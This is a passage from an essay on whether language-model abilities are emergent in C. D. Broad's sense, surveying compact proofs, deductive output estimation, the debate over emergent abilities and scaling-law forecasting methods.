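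Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the models did the task. A model gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. A proof that used part of this structure needed only about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95%. Shorter proofs that relied more on the explanation gave weaker guarantees. One took about 2²¹ operations and guaranteed only 70%, and some guaranteed almost nothing. The explanation left out small effects that looked like noise, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all combine to produce the wrong answer.

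The guarantee a proof gives thus measures how much an explanation has left out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. Researchers have since found useful proofs for models that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related operations. But people have had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. It proposes generating the proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that redescribes the first one's internal signals in simpler terms. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify more local statements about a transformer's attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for all inputs within a bounded distance of a chosen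 one.

The Alignment Research Center has mostly given up proof in favour of estimates, but it wants the estimates to be deductive. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts deductive estimates with running a model on random inputs and assuming that its outputs on the rest will be similar. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A deductive estimator with no structural reason to expect anything but 0 elsewhere should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred results give information about only those hundred inputs. Broad drew a similar contrast between deducing the properties of silver chloride and learning them from samples.

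The networks that researchers have fully worked out in this way are tiny. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) studies networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one described in detail has 10 weights and handles lists of two, so it picks the smaller number. Researchers showed from the weights that its possible inputs fall into six regions. In four of them the network is always right. In the other two it errs only in a thin sliver where the numbers are nearly equal, and the size of the sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The researchers "more-or-less" understand a network with 32 weights. In one with 432 weights, they found units that track the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy well. Checking every region would be impractical at that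 size because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

Larger networks are easier to analyse if they are untrained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights, including some with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights. They estimated the average output without running the network on any inputs. Their method summarises the signals in each layer by averages, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of the same kind, and calculates each layer's summary from the one before. For networks of fixed depth and a sufficiently demanding level of accuracy, the computation required grows in proportion to the width, while for sampling it grows with the square of the width. In some tests the method matched the accuracy of sampling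 with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Training spoils the approximation. The signals in a wide random network roughly follow a bell curve, so a few statistics capture most of what matters. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular, more complicated statistics important, and that the method would need advice about which ones to track. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the centre on estimates of this kind, calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard" and notes that existing methods break down even for random networks as depth grows. There has been some progress on language models. The 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that use the internals of small models estimate the chance of rare outputs better than simple sampling does. But nobody has come close to deducing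 what a large language model can do.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to get the missing advice by watching training as it happens. One reason is that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The centre's researchers worry that a model's weights could be scrambled in the same way, but think that someone who had watched the structure form would still understand it. The order of difficulty is the opposite for the archangel, which can get everything from the weights and has to work harder if it has only the recipe.

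### From outputs to abilities

All these deductions are about numbers, but we need more than numbers to say that a model can do arithmetic or has told a lie. Gross and colleagues could state their theorem only because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition and they chose to treat every input as equally likely.

Suppose a model receives "17 + 25 =" and gives the highest probability to the token "42". The archangel can deduce from the weights alone which numbered token is the most probable. It can also do the addition itself. But to know that the output is correct, it needs the table that matches tokens to text, and it needs to know that people use "42" to mean forty-two.

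One right answer doesn't amount to an ability, either. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance from competence, since a model may have memorised an answer or may fail when someone rephrases the question. The archangel could check every sum in every phrasing, so memorised answers would not fool it, but somebody has to decide which sums count and how many mistakes are acceptable. To deduce how often the model gets sums right in actual use, the archangel would also need to know what people ask, and the weights don't contain that information. The Alignment Research Center researcher makes the same point about how often people want help with homework rather than relationships, which one can only find out by looking.

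None of this makes arithmetic emergent in Broad's sense. An archangel that knows how a clock works can deduce where its hands will be, but it can't tell whether the clock is right without knowing the time. For that it needs a fact about something other than the clock, not a trans-ordinal law.

Lies are harder to deduce, because the archangel needs facts about the world to know that a statement about it is false. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a language model on its own has no access to an external reality against which to check its words, and that it makes sense to speak of such checks only for a larger system that includes the model. A false statement is also not a lie unless the speaker believes it is false, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. If having a belief depends on how internal states affect a model's later behavior,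 the archangel can deduce from the weights whether the model has one. If belief requires conscious experience, the archangel faces the same problem as with the smell of ammonia, which Broad said it could not deduce from the gas's microscopic structure.

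## What can be predicted from smaller models

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it, when there are no weights to examine. An archangel could work out the result from the training recipe, but people would have to train the model to find out. Developers therefore train smaller models, which cost far less, and extrapolate from the results. AI researchers usually call an ability "emergent" when this extrapolation seems unable to predict it.

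### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They infer that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. As scale increases, test scores stay near the level of guessing and then climb steeply.

One of their examples is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family of models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the family, tested each model on 2,000 random problems and counted only exactly correct answers. The model with 6.7 billion weights solved 0.9% of them, the one with 13 billion solved 8.4%, and the one with 175 billion solved about 80%. The models probably hadn't memorised the answers, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 problems.

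Emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense is much weaker than in Broad's. They rule out only extrapolation from the scores of smaller models, while Broad rules out any deduction, even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. An archangel that had seen only those scores might also fail to predict GPT-3's addition, but Broad's archangel knows the structure of what it has to predict, such as how a clock is built. A property can also be emergent in Broad's sense and easy to extrapolate. Broad would call the smell of ammonia emergent, but it gets stronger at higher concentrations, so someone could rate it at a few low concentrations and guess how strong it would be at a higher one.

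The scale at which an ability appears also varies between families of models. On one arithmetic test, Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3's score first rose clearly above zero at 13 billion weights and that of Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance after seeing one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change of design.

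### Whether the jumps come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five symbols and counts only if all five are correct. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

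| Accuracy per symbol | Average number of symbols right | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.77 |

Between the first two rows, accuracy per symbol rises by just over half, while accuracy on whole answers rises tenfold. A researcher who recorded only whole answers would see an ability appear with almost no warning.

The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less sudden. If every answer consisted of three independent digits, scores of 0.9%, 8.4% and 80% would correspond to accuracies per digit of about 21%, 44% and 93%. The last step also covers a much bigger change in scale, since the largest model has about 13 times as many weights as the second largest, which has about twice as many as the third largest.

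Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two other tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted how many symbols in each answer needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with scale. When they kept the strict rule but used many more problems, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is the right one.

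The digits of a sum are not independent, since one failure to carry can make several of them wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and treat independence as an approximation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still jumps under other scoring rules. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total improvement by the median step from one model size to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, with a median of 10. The formula gives 85/10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the 70-point jump at the end.

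Some of the jumps seem to be artefacts of scoring. But someone who needs a correct total can't use one with only four of its five digits right, so the strict score is often the one worth forecasting. A smooth curve can also hide changes that matter. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the correct answers fell smoothly as the models grew, yet the smallest models gave no sensible answer, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest answered both correctly.

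### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during its main training, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size.

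On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Schaeffer's argument would lead one to expect this threshold to vanish under a continuous score. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the threshold remained. (Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this need not reflect better answers.)

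This is good evidence that scoring rules do not create every jump. It also makes part of forecasting easier, because developers can predict a model's loss fairly well from its size and the amount of training text. But they still need to know the threshold, and Du and colleagues found theirs by training models that crossed it. Their figure of 2.2 is also specific to their text, tokens and model design.

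### How much depends on chance

Most graphs of ability against scale show one model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small transformers of each size, using hundreds of random seeds. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. Successful models first appeared abruptly, at a depth of three layers in one set of experiments, and their share then grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

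Training large models hundreds of times would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an existing model with 0.5 billion weights, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 random ways. They then trained each version on news articles mixed with a small proportion of multiple-choice exam questions. When a tenth of the mixture was exam questions, one group of models scored near 0% because they did not give a valid choice. The others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 versions of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher. Much of the apparent sudden gain in knowledge here therefore comes from learning the format. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so strict scoring did not cause the split.

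*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds similar randomness within a single training run. It follows models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds per size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned the attention patterns required for the task.

An archangel with the full recipe could deduce which group a model would end up in. People can't find out by trying the same seed on a smaller model because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting weights a seed produces at different sizes aren't meaningfully related. In such cases, people can at best use smaller models to estimate the probability of success and how well a successful model would do.

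### How accurate forecasts are now

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of smaller models. In a simple version, the part of the loss that more data can remove is proportional to D⁻ᵝ, where D is the amount of training text. If β is 0.1, ten times as much text multiplies that part of the loss by 10⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.79. Such curves for loss have held over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, as Wei and colleagues note, but a score on a particular test is harder to forecast.

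Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in method could also change the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, one research team's models followed a clean scaling law while another's did not improve steadily, although the teams used some of the same training text. Lourie and colleagues describe this as a problem with current practice, which better methods might solve.

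There are now several better methods, and some of them work even when the small models are no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave weak models extra training on the task itself. This made the ability appear at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models, and more training examples shifted it further. They fitted the shift with the formula

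E(D) = k(log D)ᵅ + C

where D is now the number of extra training examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when the ability would appear without extra training. On four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases, the models they used had needed only a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared. This was a test on known cases, since larger models had already acquired all four abilities.

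*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the tests easier by giving models hints (varying amounts of privileged information), so that even weak models score above zero. Its most striking result is on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. It used models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several families of models and three tests, two of them much harder than GSM8K, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

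This result shows that one part of Wei and colleagues' account can hold without the other. An ability can seem absent from smaller models on the ordinary test and still be predictable from them.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a neural network instead of a fixed formula to forecast the performance of other networks. They trained it on public snapshots of models at different stages of training. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tests were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. This doesn't show that it is more accurate than hinting, because the two methods were evaluated on different tests and the hinted forecasts included cases where small models score close to zero.

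*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) aims more modestly to predict which of several models will do best. It runs each model once over solutions written by experts and derives a score from the results. The score can rank models on tests such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which earlier forecasting methods had not covered.

All these methods need someone to choose a test first. Wei and colleagues suspect that nobody knows all the tasks language models can do, and an ability no one has thought to test will not appear in any forecast. Combining many tests into one index does not solve this problem, and it hides some of the changes the separate tests would reveal. A model that scores 50% on two tests has the same average as one that scores 90% on the first and 10% on the second, so an index can rise steadily while one ability jumps and another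 gets worse. The loss can also hide such changes, because it is an average over huge amounts of text.

### Training and reasoning after pretraining

Developers also train models further after pretraining, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this often brings out latent abilities. As a result, models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely in ability. The effect of further training may depend on scale. Wei and colleagues describe a study in which training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with about 100 billion. Other researchers soon achieved the same improvement in smaller models of a different design.

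What a model can do also depends on how people use it. In another of Wei and colleagues' examples, models did better when asked to write out intermediate steps before answering, but only once they reached about 100 billion weights. Someone who had tried this on small models would have concluded that longer reasoning was useless. So even if a forecast based only on pretraining is right about the model, it can be wrong about the product people eventually use.

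### Laws about models and laws about acids

Broad discusses a similar forecast in chemistry on pages 74 and 75 of *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. Once chemists had learned from known compounds that a certain group of atoms makes a compound acidic, they could predict that a new compound with that group would be an acid. Such laws are compatible with emergence, because chemists did not deduce them from the elements. Broad adds that chemistry was an extensive and reliable science long before anyone had a theory of electrons, and that it would presumably have made the same progress even if no mechanistic explanation had been possible.

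Most scaling laws resemble the law about acids, in that researchers compare finished models, find a regularity and extend it to the next model. Hu and colleagues' network is an extreme example, because it forecasts abilities without an account of how the weights produce them. An accurate forecast of this kind does not refute emergence in Broad's sense, because it does not show that anyone could deduce the ability from the parts.

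Mendeleev's prediction of germanium did show that some chemical properties were not emergent, because he reasoned from compounds of other elements. Forecasting a large model from smaller ones in the same family does not show the same thing, because the smaller models have the same kinds of parts, connected in the same kinds of ways. One could still count a smaller model as a different kind of whole, and then a good enough forecast would be evidence against emergence. It would add little, because the archangel can already deduce the large model's outputs from its weights.

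A failed forecast does not establish that an ability is emergent, even if it makes the ability seem like something that had to be "seen to be believed", as Broad says of emergent behaviour (p. 92). The forecaster may have used too strict a score, trained too few models, had an unlucky seed or not known where a threshold lay. None of these problems would prevent an archangel with the full recipe from deducing the ability.

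Some researchers have recently tried to derive scaling laws instead of fitting them, which is closer to what a mechanist would want. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how quickly the loss falls as training text increases. They use two measurements of the text, how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance and how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks given more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable numbers, and it closely matched the results when they trained models on a collection of simple stories and on text from Wikipedia.

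*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. From this it derives how fast new words appear as a text gets longer, and then limits on how fast a model's predictions can improve. This theory explains the loss by the structure of language, without first observing a series of smaller models. It doesn't predict the loss at which a model will start to add three-digit numbers correctly.
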